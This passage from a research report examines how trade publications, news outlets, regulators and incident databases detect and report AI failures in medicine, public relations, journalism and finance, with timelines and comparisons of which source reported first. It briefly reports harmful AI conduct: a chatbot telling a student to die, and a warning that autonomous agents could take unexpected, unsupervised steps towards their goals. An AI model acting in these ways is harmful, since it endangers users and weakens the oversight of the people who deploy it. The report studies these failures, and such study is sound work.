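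Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, read 429 reports about devices that contain AI. They judged that 108 (25%) might relate to the AI. Another 148 (34%) had too little information for them to decide.

*More than algorithms* (Lyell, Wang et al., 2023) classified 266 medical device events reported to the FDA between 2015 and October 2021. Patients were harmed in 16% of them, while 66% were hazards and 4% were near misses. Most of the events (82%) involved problems with the data going into the device, such as poor images. Mistakes in using the device made up only 7%, but were about four times as likely to cause harm. Manufacturers may hear less about these mistakes, since a surgeon has less reason to call the company after misreading a screen than after the screen goes blank.

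#### Reuters and the sinus surgery device

The Reuters article *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries and misidentified body parts* (February 2026) drew on reports the FDA already had about TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. The manufacturer, Acclarent, added AI to TruDi in 2021, when it had been on the market for about three years. Until then, the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Afterwards, it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, and at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Two of them reportedly had strokes after surgeons damaged a major artery.

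The FDA's system therefore had the information before Reuters did, in some cases probably by years. Reuters added a comparison of the periods before and after the AI was introduced, along with lawsuits and interviews. None of this proves that the AI caused the injuries. Surgeons may have used TruDi far more often after 2021, and the reports do not include the number of operations that went well. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns the product, said there was no credible evidence of a causal connection between the AI and the injuries.

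Reuters is a general news agency, so the trade press deserves no credit for this case, though any medical device magazine could have run the same search. The case suggests that official reports and journalism often complement each other, since the FDA received the individual reports but Reuters told the public that they might form a pattern.

### Two British cases

British trade publications also pass on official warnings. In May 2016, *Pulse*, a magazine for general practitioners (GPs), published *GPs told to review patients at risk as IT error miscalculates CV score in thousands*. The error affected the calculator for heart attack and stroke risk in SystmOne, a widely used patient-records program. The medicines and devices regulator had already told GPs to contact affected patients, but the article may have reached GPs who had missed the official message.

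The calculator, QRISK2, is a statistical formula, so many people would not call it AI. But the first version of Epic's sepsis model was also a fairly simple statistical model. A search of the medical press for "AI" or "artificial intelligence" could easily miss both.

A more recent failure involved generative AI. In July 2025, *Fortune*, a general business magazine, reported that a London patient had received an invitation to a diabetic eye screening although he did not have diabetes. Annie, an AI tool made by Anima Health, had produced a summary for his medical record that wrongly listed diabetes and suspected heart disease. It also gave the address of a nonexistent hospital in "Health City". The practice's representative said that a member of staff had noticed the error but saved the wrong version by mistake.

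The patient discovered the problem only because a nurse asked him about the screening. If the tool had instead left a real diagnosis out of his record, he would never have received an invitation, and the error would have been harder to notice. Press reports about AI scribes and summaries may therefore overrepresent invented conditions relative to omissions.

### Why people in medicine stay silent

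Patient confidentiality makes these stories hard to report and check. Security Health Plan and UnitedHealthcare declined to discuss individual patients with STAT, citing privacy law. NaviHealth would not discuss Gary Bent, who had developed meningitis soon after it cut off payment for his care, unless his widow signed a waiver. She had already described his treatment under oath to a Senate subcommittee. An insurer can therefore leave a family's account unanswered, so a reporter has to rely on medical records and court rulings, and most patients have no lawyer or ruling.

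The people with the most evidence may also take the greatest risk by speaking to reporters. A nursing home director asked STAT for anonymity to protect the home's relationship with the insurers that paid it. Most of the former NaviHealth employees also asked for anonymity because they feared professional and legal retaliation.

Fear of liability may also keep doctors quiet. ACSH's *A.I. Systems Diagnosing Sepsis*, an opinion piece, argues that the user, not Epic, would be liable if a patient sued over sepsis that the model had missed. If so, a doctor who publicly blames the model may be helping the patient's lawyers. It is hard to know how many doctors think this way.

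Vendors' secrecy makes it harder for hospitals to recognise a fault. Karandeep Singh, who led the Michigan study, told the trade publication Contagion that it was hard to know how far to trust a developer's confidential information sheet without an independent evaluation (*Evaluation of sepsis prediction tool raises questions about proprietary tools*). A hospital that cannot compare its results with anyone else's may blame frequent false alarms on its own patients or settings.

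Contracts can also restrict what customers reveal. Since 2020, federal rules have largely barred developers of certified health-records software from forbidding users to discuss safety problems. But those rules do not cover every AI product, and a hospital that receives money for adopting a vendor's tools may prefer to complain privately. In IBM's case, customers complained privately. A doctor at Jupiter, the Florida hospital that had called Watson "a worldwide consultation", told IBM that the hospital had bought the product for marketing and could not use it for most cases. The public learned of this only when STAT obtained the slides.

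## Public relations: fake experts and fabricated content

Companies pay public relations (PR) agencies to get them mentioned in the news, often by offering journalists an expert to quote. Journalists post questions on services such as Qwoted and ResponseSource, and agencies or experts reply with comments. A chatbot can write a usable comment in seconds, even for an expert who doesn't exist.

Fake experts are the best-documented AI failure in communications work. People have also used AI to write whole articles under invented names and to pose as publicists. Chatbots have made up quotations from real clients, automated news articles have misreported company announcements, and companies' own chatbots have given customers strange answers.

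A fake expert leaves no court filing or device report, so someone has to become suspicious of the name and check it. In Britain, Press Gazette has done much of this checking. It is a trade publication for the journalists and publishers whom fake experts try to deceive, not for PR staff.

### Fake experts in the British press

In April 2025, Press Gazette reported that British and American news outlets were widely quoting fake and dubious experts. The speed of the experts' replies suggested that they were using AI, according to *AI in journalism*, Press Gazette's running list of AI mistakes in the press (Tobitt, 2026). The businesses behind the experts sold products such as CBD oil, vapes and essay-writing services, and apparently wanted links from well-known news sites because such links help a shop rank higher in Google's results.

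Publishers removed or amended dozens of stories. Ponsford (2025) reported in *PR industry alarmed at rise of fake commenters exposed by Press Gazette* that the BBC took down one article and a national publisher called all its freelance contributors to warn them. News UK, Reach and Yahoo News also removed stories, according to Press Gazette's *Journalists are adding extra checks to keep ahead of the fake experts*.

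At least one agency had automated the writing of expert quotes. Press Gazette found that Wellstone PR, in Lithuania, was selling Synapse, a tool that drew on books, podcasts and reports to generate quotes in reply to journalists' requests. The PR podcast Stories and Strategies later discussed the tool in *When the Media Quote Isn't Human*.

*Named* (Waugh, January 2026) listed more than 50 apparently fake experts who had appeared over 1,000 times in the British press. Three related home-improvement websites accounted for more than 20 of them. Pressflow, a request service, told Waugh that 37 people had signed up in one surge and that it had rejected 25 of them because it doubted they were genuine.

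The next month, Waugh and Ponsford's *Faces of fakery* (2026) examined 250 articles that quoted experts, 50 from each of five British newspapers. In 24 of them (about 10%), the expert did not exist, was impossible to trace or had no name. *The Sun* deleted five articles. Press Gazette had chosen newspapers that it already knew had published fakes, so the rate for the British press as a whole is probably lower. The PR studio NeoMam helped Press Gazette and published its own account, *The Rise of Untraceable Experts in UK Press*. NeoMam campaigns against deceptive PR and presumably competes with agencies that practise it.

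AI may have played little part in some of these cases, since a marketing department can invent an expert without it. The only criterion for Waugh's list was that an expert did not appear to exist. The home-improvement sites had been sending out fake comments for about four years, so the earliest comments may predate ChatGPT.

It can also be unclear what counts as fake. Global Work and Travel admitted that its travel expert, Jessie Chambers, was not a real person, but said that her comments reflected the knowledge of its staff. Press Gazette removed another name from its list after a dating website defended its spokeswoman's experience and said it had not supplied the photograph that raised suspicion.

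The problem continued after the exposure. Reach told Waugh and Ponsford that well-established agencies it had trusted were now sending fake quotes. In September 2026, 17 months after the first investigation, Press Gazette reported on an apparently fake art therapist whom outlets including *Forbes*, *Glamour* and *Vice* had quoted more than 30 times in recent months.

### The "Margaux Blanchard" articles

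Someone using the name Margaux Blanchard sold articles to magazines and websites. Most of the dates below come from Tobitt (2025), *Wired and Business Insider remove ‘AI-written’ freelance articles*.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Business Insider publishes two personal essays by Blanchard, and SFGate publishes a feature about Disneyland fans |
| May | *Wired* publishes an article about weddings in online games, then removes it two weeks later |
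| Early August | Blanchard offers an article to Jacob Furedi, editor of the magazine *Dispatch* |
| 15 August | Furedi accuses Blanchard of fabricating stories |
| 19 August | Press Gazette contacts Business Insider, which removes both essays within two and a half hours |
| 21 August | Press Gazette publishes its investigation, and the *Guardian*, Futurism and others follow the same day |
| September | Business Insider has removed 38 essays after a wider review |

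The proposal was about Gravemont, a supposed former mining town in Colorado that does not exist. Furedi became suspicious because the proposal read like ChatGPT's writing and he could not find the town online. When he asked to see the public records that Blanchard claimed to have requested, Blanchard ignored the question.

Furedi alerted Press Gazette, which searched for the people named in Blanchard's published work. It found no trace of a Chicago wedding officiant quoted in *Wired*. The Disneyland feature described a woman with over 100,000 followers, but the closest match was an Instagram account with 230. Press Gazette found seven articles in six publications, and all six eventually removed them.

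*Wired* had worked out what happened about three months earlier. Tobitt reports in *Wired says ‘AI-written’ story did not have ‘proper fact-check process’* that Blanchard could not supply the details needed for *Wired*'s payment system and insisted on PayPal or a cheque. An editor ran the article through two AI-detection tools, and both classified it as probably human-written. *Wired* checked further, concluded that the story was an AI fabrication and replaced it with a note saying the story did not meet editorial standards. The note did not mention AI or fake sources, so it was little use to Furedi or any other editor Blanchard approached that summer.

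Several editors had also turned Blanchard down without saying so publicly. One had made up an interviewee to show what a good proposal might contain, and Blanchard promptly offered to interview that person.

Press Gazette published only hours before the general press, but the other outlets were following its work. TheWrap's *Publications Including Wired, Business Insider Take Down Apparently Fake Articles*, for example, credits Press Gazette. Without its investigation, the story might have remained unpublished in several editors' inboxes.

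### What the databases recorded

The OECD's monitor, AIM, recorded the case quickly. Its entry, *Major Publications Retract AI-Generated Articles by Fake Journalist* (OECD, 2025), is dated 21 August and lists 21 articles. None is from Press Gazette, so AIM probably learned of the case from outlets that followed it up.

AIM's software classified 20 of the articles as describing an incident. The exception was *'Wired' And 'Business Insider' Take Down AI-Generated Articles* from MediaPost, a trade site for marketing and advertising staff. The software classified this article as covering editorial procedures and describing no harm. If MediaPost had been the only outlet to cover Blanchard, AIM would probably not have recorded an incident. An article that explains to professionals how a mistake happened may include little about who was hurt, so automated sorting could be more likely to miss trade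 reports.

The AI Incident Database seems to have missed the case for at least 11 months. Its newsletter, *AI Incident Roundup*, lists the titles of 466 incidents added from August 2025 to July 2026, and none mentions Blanchard or fake experts supplied to journalists. Editors could have attached the story to an older entry. They could also have added it after July, since the database had reached incident 1812 by November 2026.

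Press Gazette's running list, which allows a rough comparison of coverage, has 16 entries for the same 12 months. Two of them concern Blanchard and the Business Insider review that followed. Judging by their titles, only two of the 16 cases were among the AIID's new incidents: fabricated quotations in Ars Technica, a technology news site, and an opinion article that the *Sydney Morning Herald* removed because its author had used AI. The AIID's definition probably doesn't explain the difference, because several of the missing cases involve fabricated quotations, as the Ars Technica case did.

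Press Gazette's list also has gaps. For example, it omits a case in the AIID in which the Norwegian news agency NTB withdrew a report in October 2025 after an AI tool allegedly introduced fabricated quotes.

### Scarce reporting from PR publications

The PR trade titles *PRWeek*, PRovoke Media and *O'Dwyer's* do not appear to have broken any of these stories. This finding is tentative because their archives could contain exclusives that nobody else followed up, and *PRWeek* keeps some of its articles behind a paywall.

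Other communications publications mostly repeated what journalists had found. Communicate magazine (2026) summarised Press Gazette's list of 50 experts ten days after it appeared. PRSA's *PR Firm Used AI-Generated Publicists to Pitch Journalists* (2026), published in the Public Relations Society of America's magazine in September 2026, summarised a Futurism investigation. A Futurism reporter had noticed that a publicist's photograph carried the watermark of a website that generates faces. The Movchan Agency, a British firm, had invented the publicist, and its clients said they had not known. *When AI starts pretending to be your PR team, it's a problem* (2026), from the technology news site Tech.eu, quoted the founder of another agency, who considered the issue much wider than one firm.

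This pattern makes sense given who reads each publication. Journalists want to know who is deceiving them. PR titles serve the industry that includes the deceivers, and may depend on it for advertising.

Practitioners describe failures they have seen themselves. In PRNEWS's *The PR Struggle to Fix AI-Generated News Errors*, a former reporter recounts how AI-generated articles caused trouble for a publicly traded client that had just announced very good news in late 2024. Getting corrections meant asking "robots", and that was not going well. Weingarten, in *Your Client Said What?*, a newsletter for PR staff, warns that chatbots can invent convincing client quotations, and mentions that one monitoring tool caught an example Google's alerts had missed.

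These accounts suggest that PR publications are more useful for finding failures that national newspapers are likely to miss than for finding the big ones early. A national newspaper has little reason to cover one company's misreported announcement, though the error could matter a good deal to the company's shareholders. But the PRNEWS writer does not name the client, which makes the account hard for an outsider to check or for an AIID editor to list.

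### Why these failures are hard to observe

Agencies promise their clients discretion, and a client rarely wants an article about a mistake that has just embarrassed it. The people responsible can also be hard to reach. When Press Gazette challenged three linked agencies over press releases that seemed to be written by AI and to feature fake people, none of their staff replied.

No regulator collects reports of AI failures from PR agencies. These failures mostly harm reputations, and a person who complains may never find out whether AI was involved. In August 2025, the *Daily Mail* published a confession by "Anna Melton" about taking cocaine at a child's birthday party. The real Anna Melton, a former journalist who works in PR, had nothing to do with it, but the article matched her name, her husband's line of work and her young sons. She suspected that AI had written it.

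Melton's solicitor, Cochrane (2026), reports in *Artemus Jones in the 21st Century* that the publisher said it had made up the name and the story but denied using AI. IPSO, the complaints body for most British newspapers, took no action. Melton sued for libel, and the publisher apologised and agreed to pay substantial damages. Most people whose reputations suffer in this way will not sue. It is not clear from the public record whether Melton's case was an AI failure.

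Fake experts also fit the databases' definitions of harm poorly. Bad medical advice from a fake doctor could injure readers, but they lose little if sound advice about cleaning a kettle comes from someone who does not exist. AIM treated the Blanchard articles as harmful because they misled readers and damaged trust, but another editor or classifier might decide that a fake cleaning expert harmed nobody. AIID editors can also treat a pattern as one incident or as an issue, so Waugh's list of more than 50 experts might produce a single entry or none.

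Chatbot failures are easier to notice when the chatbot deals with the public than when a PR agency privately asks one for a quote. For example, the AIID lists a case from February 2026 in which Olive, the supermarket chain Woolworths' assistant, reportedly told callers anecdotes about an "angry mother".

AI developers sometimes have evidence that journalists lack. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that people using ChatGPT accounts originating in Iran had placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, under seven false names, since July 2025. OpenAI had access to the accounts' prompts, while the editors had only the finished articles.

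### Fabricated material in trade publications

Trade publications also buy freelance articles and quote outside experts, so they can be deceived in the same ways. In September 2025, the *Journal of the Law Society of Scotland* published an article on high-street law firms by a freelance writer called Victoria Goldiee. Its editor removed the article on 31 October and apologised, saying that the quotations were likely to be fabricated.

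The journal *Science* paid £1,000 to someone impersonating a real science journalist and took three months to discover it. The impostor seems to have used AI to write the article, which included two quotations from other writers' stories.

One successful deception makes the next one easier. Blanchard sent editors links to earlier articles as proof of experience. After the Canadian magazine *Policy Options* published work by an apparently AI-generated writer, its editor described "a form of trust cascade in which publication itself becomes a credential". A fake expert could gain credibility in the same way and might then be quoted in a story about an AI failure. An incident database that counted each article as separate evidence would make any error in the quotation look better supported than it was.

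Sometimes a publication's owner is responsible for the fabricated content. Clickout Media, a search-marketing agency, bought Esports Insider, which covers the business of competitive gaming, along with other gaming sites. In February 2026, Press Gazette reported that the sites had dismissed staff and replaced them with AI writers with fake photographs and biographies. Space Daily, which covers the space industry, published an article that opened with a chatbot's message to its user: "Now I have all the verified sources I need." A researcher who chose trade titles to monitor in 2024 might therefore now be collecting machine-written articles from them.

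Publications that report on AI errors are also vulnerable to them. Ars Technica published fabricated quotations in a story by its senior AI reporter, whom it later fired, according to OECD's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI-Generated Fabricated Quotes Published* (2026). In the *Columbia Journalism Review*'s *Did I Really Say That?* (2026), a contributor describes being misquoted by a European journalist who had used AI to summarise an issue of the magazine.

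Financial publications have had similar trouble. Press Gazette found four apparently fake journalists who had promoted particular cryptocurrencies. *Four Financial Journalists Accused of Being Fake AI-Generated Puppets That Shill Crypto* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) lists *Forbes*, Investing.com and the cryptocurrency news site CoinTelegraph among the outlets that published them. Readers who acted on those articles could have lost money.

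## Finance: losses, disclosures and professional reports

Financial firms can usually keep an AI failure private. A bank that loses money on a faulty model may have to tell only its regulator, whereas a lawyer's invented citation appears in a public court file. The trade titles covering finance include *American Banker*, *Accounting Today*, *Insurance Journal* and, for risk managers, *Risk.net*. In 2026, banking and insurance titles published a good deal about AI risks but seem to have broken few stories about failures at named firms.

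### Why financial failures stay private

Financial firms report serious operational failures, but mostly to regulators. Gupta, Papyshev and Kwok explain in *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (2025) that these reports rarely become public because disclosure could unsettle markets, reveal proprietary methods or help other traders exploit a firm's weakness. American bank supervisors also generally forbid banks to disclose examination findings.

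Regulators sometimes share what they learn through confidential advisories to chief risk officers and other senior staff, often with sensitive details removed, according to Gupta and colleagues. These advisories could be excellent early warnings for the banks that receive them, but journalists and database editors won't see them unless someone leaks them. The American non-profit MITRE runs another channel, where companies can report attacks on AI systems in confidence. Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* describes the channel for compliance staff, but most of the article is behind a paywall.

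Small losses from AI failures can go unnoticed among ordinary costs. Suppose a bank's chatbot wrongly tells 400 customers that a transfer is free. The bank refunds $25 to each and records the $10,000 as a customer service expense. No customer has a reason to sue, and nobody could tell from the bank's accounts that a chatbot was responsible. A larger dispute may end in a settlement that bars both sides from discussing it.

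It can also be hard to show that a model was at fault for a bad decision. Even a good credit model approves some borrowers who later default, so one bad loan proves very little. Finding a fault would require comparing thousands of decisions with their outcomes, and usually only the lender has those records.

Cyberattacks raise a similar problem. Mengesha and colleagues looked for data breaches at large financial firms in which the attackers had used AI. For the two years to October 2025, they found three in the AIID and seven in AIM. Over the same period, Verizon counted 2,227 confirmed breaches at financial and insurance organisations of all sizes, but its figures do not show how many involved AI. The true number of AI-assisted breaches at large firms could be far higher than either database records.

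Banks have also promised investors billions of dollars in benefits from AI that their current projects could not deliver, according to Evident AI researchers cited in American Banker's *Pressure, FOMO*. A consultant told the publication that many institutions were "stuck in pilot purgatory". A bank that has promised more than its projects can deliver has an extra reason to say nothing about one that failed.

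Compliance staff can have trouble following failures at other firms. Between January and April 2026, Mengesha and colleagues consulted 42 AI risk and safety professionals, seven of them in banking, insurance or payments. The financial interviewees described compliance teams that relied on informally shared news links because they had no reliable way to track incidents. Seven people are too few to represent the industry, but if their experience is typical, a trade report may influence a bank's controls only when somebody happens to forward it, and recipients without a subscription may be unable to read it.

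### What the trade titles report

Much of the coverage concerns hazards. In June 2026, *Another potential AI problem* (Crosman, 2026) reported in *American Banker* that bank leaders were starting to worry about automation complacency, in which workers stop noticing the mistakes of a model that is usually right. Three months later, the same publication ran an opinion piece by Galletti (2026), *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems*, about programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Galletti warned that an agent could take an unexpected step towards its assigned goal and create a weakness that is hard to spot at the time. A risk manager might find such warnings useful, but the AIID could list them only as issues because they do not describe a specific event.

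Insurers have a direct interest in AI failures because they may have to pay for them. In *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, a July article in *Claims Journal*, Jergler (2026) reported that insurers appeared to be preparing to exclude AI risks from their policies. An exclusion suggests that an insurer is worried about future claims, but it is not evidence that the insurer has already paid any.

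A November article in *Claims Journal* came closer to describing actual failures. In *After the Rush to Build*, Lomond (2026) writes that a small team can build an AI tool to read medical records in a few weeks, but that many insurers have learned that keeping it accurate on live claims is harder. The article is sponsored content from SiftMed, which sells software for reviewing medical records, so it may also be an argument for buying a tool instead of building one.

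Some failures are too spread out to be recorded as incidents. CXM's *US Bank App AI Assistants Handle Simple Jobs but Leave Customers Stuck* summarises four customer surveys that J.D. Power ran in 2026. AI assistants in American bank and credit card apps handled routine requests well but let customers down when they tried to report fraud or dispute a charge. A customer who cannot report fraud promptly could lose money, but a satisfaction survey does not identify individual losses.

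Trade publications name companies when someone sues them. *Insurance Journal* promptly published Jones's *California Sues OpenAI Over AI Models' Attacks on Hugging Face, Other Companies* (2026) on 17 November 2026, but the state's attorney general had already announced the lawsuit the day before.

A trade publication can also blame the wrong company. An American Banker opinion piece about Bank of America's struggles with AI originally attributed some internal emails to the bank's employees. The emails were from Nvidia, the chip maker, and the editors added a correction. Anyone who had copied the first version into a database would have recorded the emails as evidence against the bank.

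### AI agents in customers' bank accounts

In 2026, American banks had to decide what to do about customers who gave AI agents their online banking passwords. The trade press raised the problem early. On 16 June, Pape (2026) reported in *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* that two industry leaders at an *American Banker* conference had said banks did not design their fraud and identity controls for software that acts as the customer.

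Four months later, on 19 October, *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026), from the payments industry news site PYMNTS, reported that four of the biggest American banks were turning away agents that used a customer's login. Outside agents could see accounts but not move money on their own.

The story reached wider audiences that week. The technology site TechRadar published Hale's *US banks have detected unvetted AI agents accessing customer bank accounts* (2026) on 23 October, and CBS News published *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026) at about the same time. A month later, *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (Michelle, 2026), in the general business magazine *Black Enterprise*, reported that customers might have to pay for their agents' errors.

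*American Banker* published its warning 129 days before TechRadar's story, but this gap is not strictly lead time, because *American Banker* described a weakness and TechRadar described agents that had entered accounts. PYMNTS reported the banks' response four days before TechRadar. However, PYMNTS was summarizing a week of decisions by different banks, so another outlet may well have reported some of them first.

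The case also looks more like a hazard than an incident. The headlines concern access and liability rather than customers' losses, and an agent does no harm merely by having access to an account with the customer's permission. Still, a bank's fraud team would have been much better off learning about the problem in June than in October.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

Deloitte is one of the "Big Four" accounting and consulting firms. In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired it to review a welfare system that automatically penalises jobseekers, according to City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report*. Deloitte's 237-page report cited academic papers that did not exist and contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment.

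| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 July | The department publishes the report |
| Late August | The *Australian Financial Review* reports the errors |
| 26 September | Deloitte dates its revised version |
| 3 October | The revised version appears on the department's website |
| 4 October | The *Australian Financial Review* reports that Deloitte will refund part of its fee |
| 7 October | International outlets cover the refund |

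Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, spotted the errors. They included more than a dozen fabricated points attributed to his colleagues, according to Accounting Times, an Australian trade publication. But PQ Magazine's *AI errors 'star' in Deloitte report* mentions only three nonexistent academic references and the court quotation.

Rudge alerted the media, and Paul Karp of the *Australian Financial Review* first reported the problem. The news-summary site Briefly dates his story to late August, when the faulty references had been on a public website for seven or eight weeks. As with the early filings in Mata v. Avianca, the errors sat undiscovered in a public document until someone with the right knowledge checked the sources.

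Deloitte disclosed in the revised version that it had used Azure OpenAI, a generative AI service. Fortune (2025) and the Associated Press article in Newsday (2025) reported that the full fee was about US$290,000, or A$440,000. Deloitte maintained that the corrections did not affect its findings or recommendations. Rudge replied that nobody could trust recommendations based on such a flawed method.

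The Australian Financial Review reported the refund in *Deloitte to Refund Government After Admitting AI Errors in $440K Report* (2025), five or six weeks after its first story. That story may well have contributed to the refund, because it exposed errors that Deloitte then corrected.

The *Australian Financial Review* is general business press, so this case does not count as a success for trade publications. The accounting press seems to have followed the newspaper. *Accounting Times* reprinted an article from a sister publication, *Cyber Daily*, that credited Karp and Rudge. Both that article and the one in *PQ Magazine* cover the refund, so they appeared at least five weeks after the newspaper's first report.

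It is unclear when the AIID and AIM recorded the case, so the newspaper's lead over them is unknown. Given how AIM works, it would probably have recorded the failure either in late August, if several outlets repeated the first story, or in early October, when the refund made international news.

In November, Fortune (2025) reported similar allegations about a million-dollar Deloitte report for a government in Canada. Officials who had seen the Australian coverage would have had good reason to check the references in other reports by consultants.

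### What companies tell their investors

Companies with shares on American stock markets must describe their material risks in public filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Among companies in the S&P 500 share index, 12% named AI as a material risk in these filings in 2023, and 72% did by 2025.

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, November 2026) compared such filings with AI failures that were already public. It used 9,001 incidents from AIM, the AIID and a similar database, AIAAIC, and 18,229 filings by 328 companies that had provided or used the AI systems involved. Language models sorted the incidents and the risks in the filings into 24 types, such as privacy violations or false information.

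The researchers had company filings from before and after 1,901 incidents. They checked whether each company had disclosed that type of risk beforehand, and whether it disclosed the risk in its next regular filing or reported the incident separately.

| Category | Disclosed before the incident? | Disclosed afterwards? | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | Yes | Yes | 845 (44.5%) |
| Eventually disclosed | No | Yes | 99 (5.2%) |
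| Dropped | Yes | No | 7 (0.4%) |
| Missed | No | No | 950 (50.0%) |

Half of the incidents therefore involved a type of risk that the company had not disclosed before the event or soon after it. In November 2024, for example, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. The filings of Google's owner, Alphabet, contained no matching risk, so the researchers classed that incident as missed. In the same month, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Alphabet had already disclosed that type of risk, so the incident counts as covered.

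The share of missed incidents was 33% for system failures, which include errors and security weaknesses, and 98% for social harms such as disinformation. The overall share has fallen from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026.

Companies reported the incident itself in only 33 cases (1.7%). A filing that says AI "may produce inaccurate output" can count as covering a failure without revealing that one has happened. For early warning, the 1.7% matters more than the 50%, and such a low rate suggests that filings are a poor substitute for journalism.

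The 50% figure depends on how finely the researchers divided the risks. When they used seven broad categories instead of 24 types, they classed 42% of incidents as missed, and when they counted any mention of an AI harm as a match, the share fell to 26%. But a company needed only to disclose the same type of risk to count as a match, even if it described the danger poorly. Requiring a closer match would push the share of missed incidents above 50%.

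"Missed" also does not mean that a company broke the law. Allmendinger and colleagues had data on disclosures but not on costs, so they could not tell whether a company left out a risk because it was too small to matter to investors. The language models may also have misread some incidents or filings, although the main model agreed closely with a human coder in a check of 100 incidents.

We can learn little about banks in particular from these results. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft account for 76% of the matched incidents, and the sample excludes private companies such as OpenAI. All the incidents also came from databases that rely on media coverage, so the study cannot count failures that a bank kept out of both its filings and the news.

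Companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk beforehand in 58% of incidents involving systems they only provided to others, but in 24% of those involving systems they only used. This difference may still apply to finance, because banks buy many of their AI tools from suppliers. If banks behave like the other companies in the sample, their filings are likely to be less informative than those of their suppliers.

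### Trading errors and the August 2024 sell-off

Gupta and colleagues argue that incident databases systematically miss failures in capital markets, where investors trade shares, bonds and similar assets. They searched regulators' websites for cases since 2010 and found 20 trading errors that they attribute to AI-driven systems. None of the 20 was in any of the four databases they checked, which included the AIID and AIAAIC.

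This is good evidence of a gap, though the sample is small to generalise from. The regulators had already published these cases, so confidentiality cannot explain why they were missing. Perhaps no contributor submitted them, or perhaps database editors would not call them AI, because some trading algorithms follow a few fixed rules and learn nothing from data. Gupta and colleagues did not include AIM in the comparison or check whether trade titles such as *Risk.net* had covered the 20 errors. Loss databases compiled from public reports might also contain some of them.

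To fill the gap, Gupta and colleagues propose a partly public database to which only regulators would contribute. It would omit incident dates so that nobody could identify the firms. That might persuade more regulators to take part, but it would make the database useless for showing who reported a failure first. They tested the design on 2,999 artificial records generated from the 20 real cases, so the patterns they found are not evidence of how often AI fails in real markets.

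Gupta and colleagues' main example is the market turmoil of 5 August 2024, when Japan's TOPIX share index fell 12% in a day and American shares also dropped sharply. They cite a speech by Tobias Adrian, a senior official at the International Monetary Fund, as suggesting that AI-driven trading may have influenced the sell-off. They treat the sell-off's absence from the databases as a sign of a gap in coverage.

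Adrian's 2024 speech, *Artificial Intelligence and its Impact on Financial Markets and Financial Stability*, is weaker evidence than this implies. Adrian referred to reports that hedge funds had amplified the turmoil by acting at once when their algorithms detected falling prices and rising volatility. Adrian did not say that AI had started the sell-off, and an algorithm that sells when prices fall need not involve AI. Adrian also said that sophisticated autonomous AI traders still seemed far off.

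Economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks, attributed the episode to an interest rate rise in Japan and disappointing American employment data, not to AI (Aquilina, Lombardi and colleagues, 2024, *The market turbulence and carry trade unwind of August 2024*). Many investors had borrowed cheaply in yen to buy assets that paid more elsewhere. When prices moved against them, lenders and exchanges demanded more collateral, and investors had to sell, which pushed prices down further.

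Aquilina and colleagues mention AI only in connection with a fall in technology shares in July. They add that some hedge funds' momentum strategies, which follow market trends, may have made matters worse. They do not attribute those trades to AI either, although the trades are probably the closest thing in their account to Adrian's algorithms.

The VIX, an index of expected volatility in American shares, rose 180% before the market opened that day. In *Anatomy of the VIX spike in August 2024*, Todorov and Vilkov (2024) conclude that dealers widening the gap between their buying and selling prices for options probably played a key role. The index uses the midpoint between those prices, so it can rise even if nobody trades. In their example, a dealer first offers to buy at 5 cents and sell at 15, a midpoint of 10. If the dealer becomes nervous and changes the prices to 10 and 30 cents, the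 midpoint doubles to 20.

In October 2024, the IMF reported that most current uses of AI in markets appeared to extend existing trends, and that larger changes were a concern for the medium to long term. That month, The National (2024) quoted Adrian as calling the August episode "more like a blip in retrospect".

AI's role in the sell-off is therefore not established, and nobody has publicly identified an AI system that contributed to it. The AIID may have been right to leave the sell-off out. The 20 trading errors are much better evidence for Gupta and colleagues' argument.

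Specialist titles did cover the sell-off itself quickly. *Risk.net* reported on 7 August, two days after the crash, that demands for extra collateral had tripled, and Aquilina and colleagues cited the article in their analysis 20 days later. FX Markets' *BIS says carry trade unwind is part of broader pattern* later covered further BIS research for currency traders. That research also identified investors' rush to reduce their borrowing as a cause.

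## How to measure whether a source is earlier or more complete

In the cases from law, medicine, public relations and finance, trade publications sometimes reported first and sometimes weeks after general news outlets. The table lists the seven cases with at least a rough date for both a trade report and a general news report. "Ahead" means the trade report came first.

| Case | First trade report | Compared with general news | Compared with the AIID entry |
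|---|---|---|---|
| Mata v. Avianca | 27 May 2023, if the Volokh Conspiracy counts | Same day at best | At most 52 days ahead |
| Watson's unsafe recommendations | 25 July 2018 | 2 days ahead | Roughly 3 to 5 years ahead |
| Epic's sepsis model | Between 21 June and 26 July 2021 | Between 2 days ahead and 35 days behind | At most about 2 years ahead |
| nH Predict | 13 March 2023 | At most about 8 months ahead | At most 2 years ahead |
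| "Margaux Blanchard" | 21 August 2025 | Hours ahead | Probably at least 11 months ahead |
| Banks turning away AI agents | 19 October 2026 | 4 days ahead | Unknown |
| Deloitte's Australian report | October 2025 | At least 5 weeks behind | Unknown |

AIM is missing from the table because the dates on its pages do not show when an entry became public.

Trade publications reported the story before general news in four of the seven cases, but in three of those four they led by no more than four days. The median lead is between zero and two days, depending on when the first trade report about Epic appeared. The mean is about four weeks if the lead on nH Predict was the full eight months, and nearly all of that mean comes from this one case. The leads over the AIID look much longer, but several are only upper limits, and the Watson story is older than the public database.

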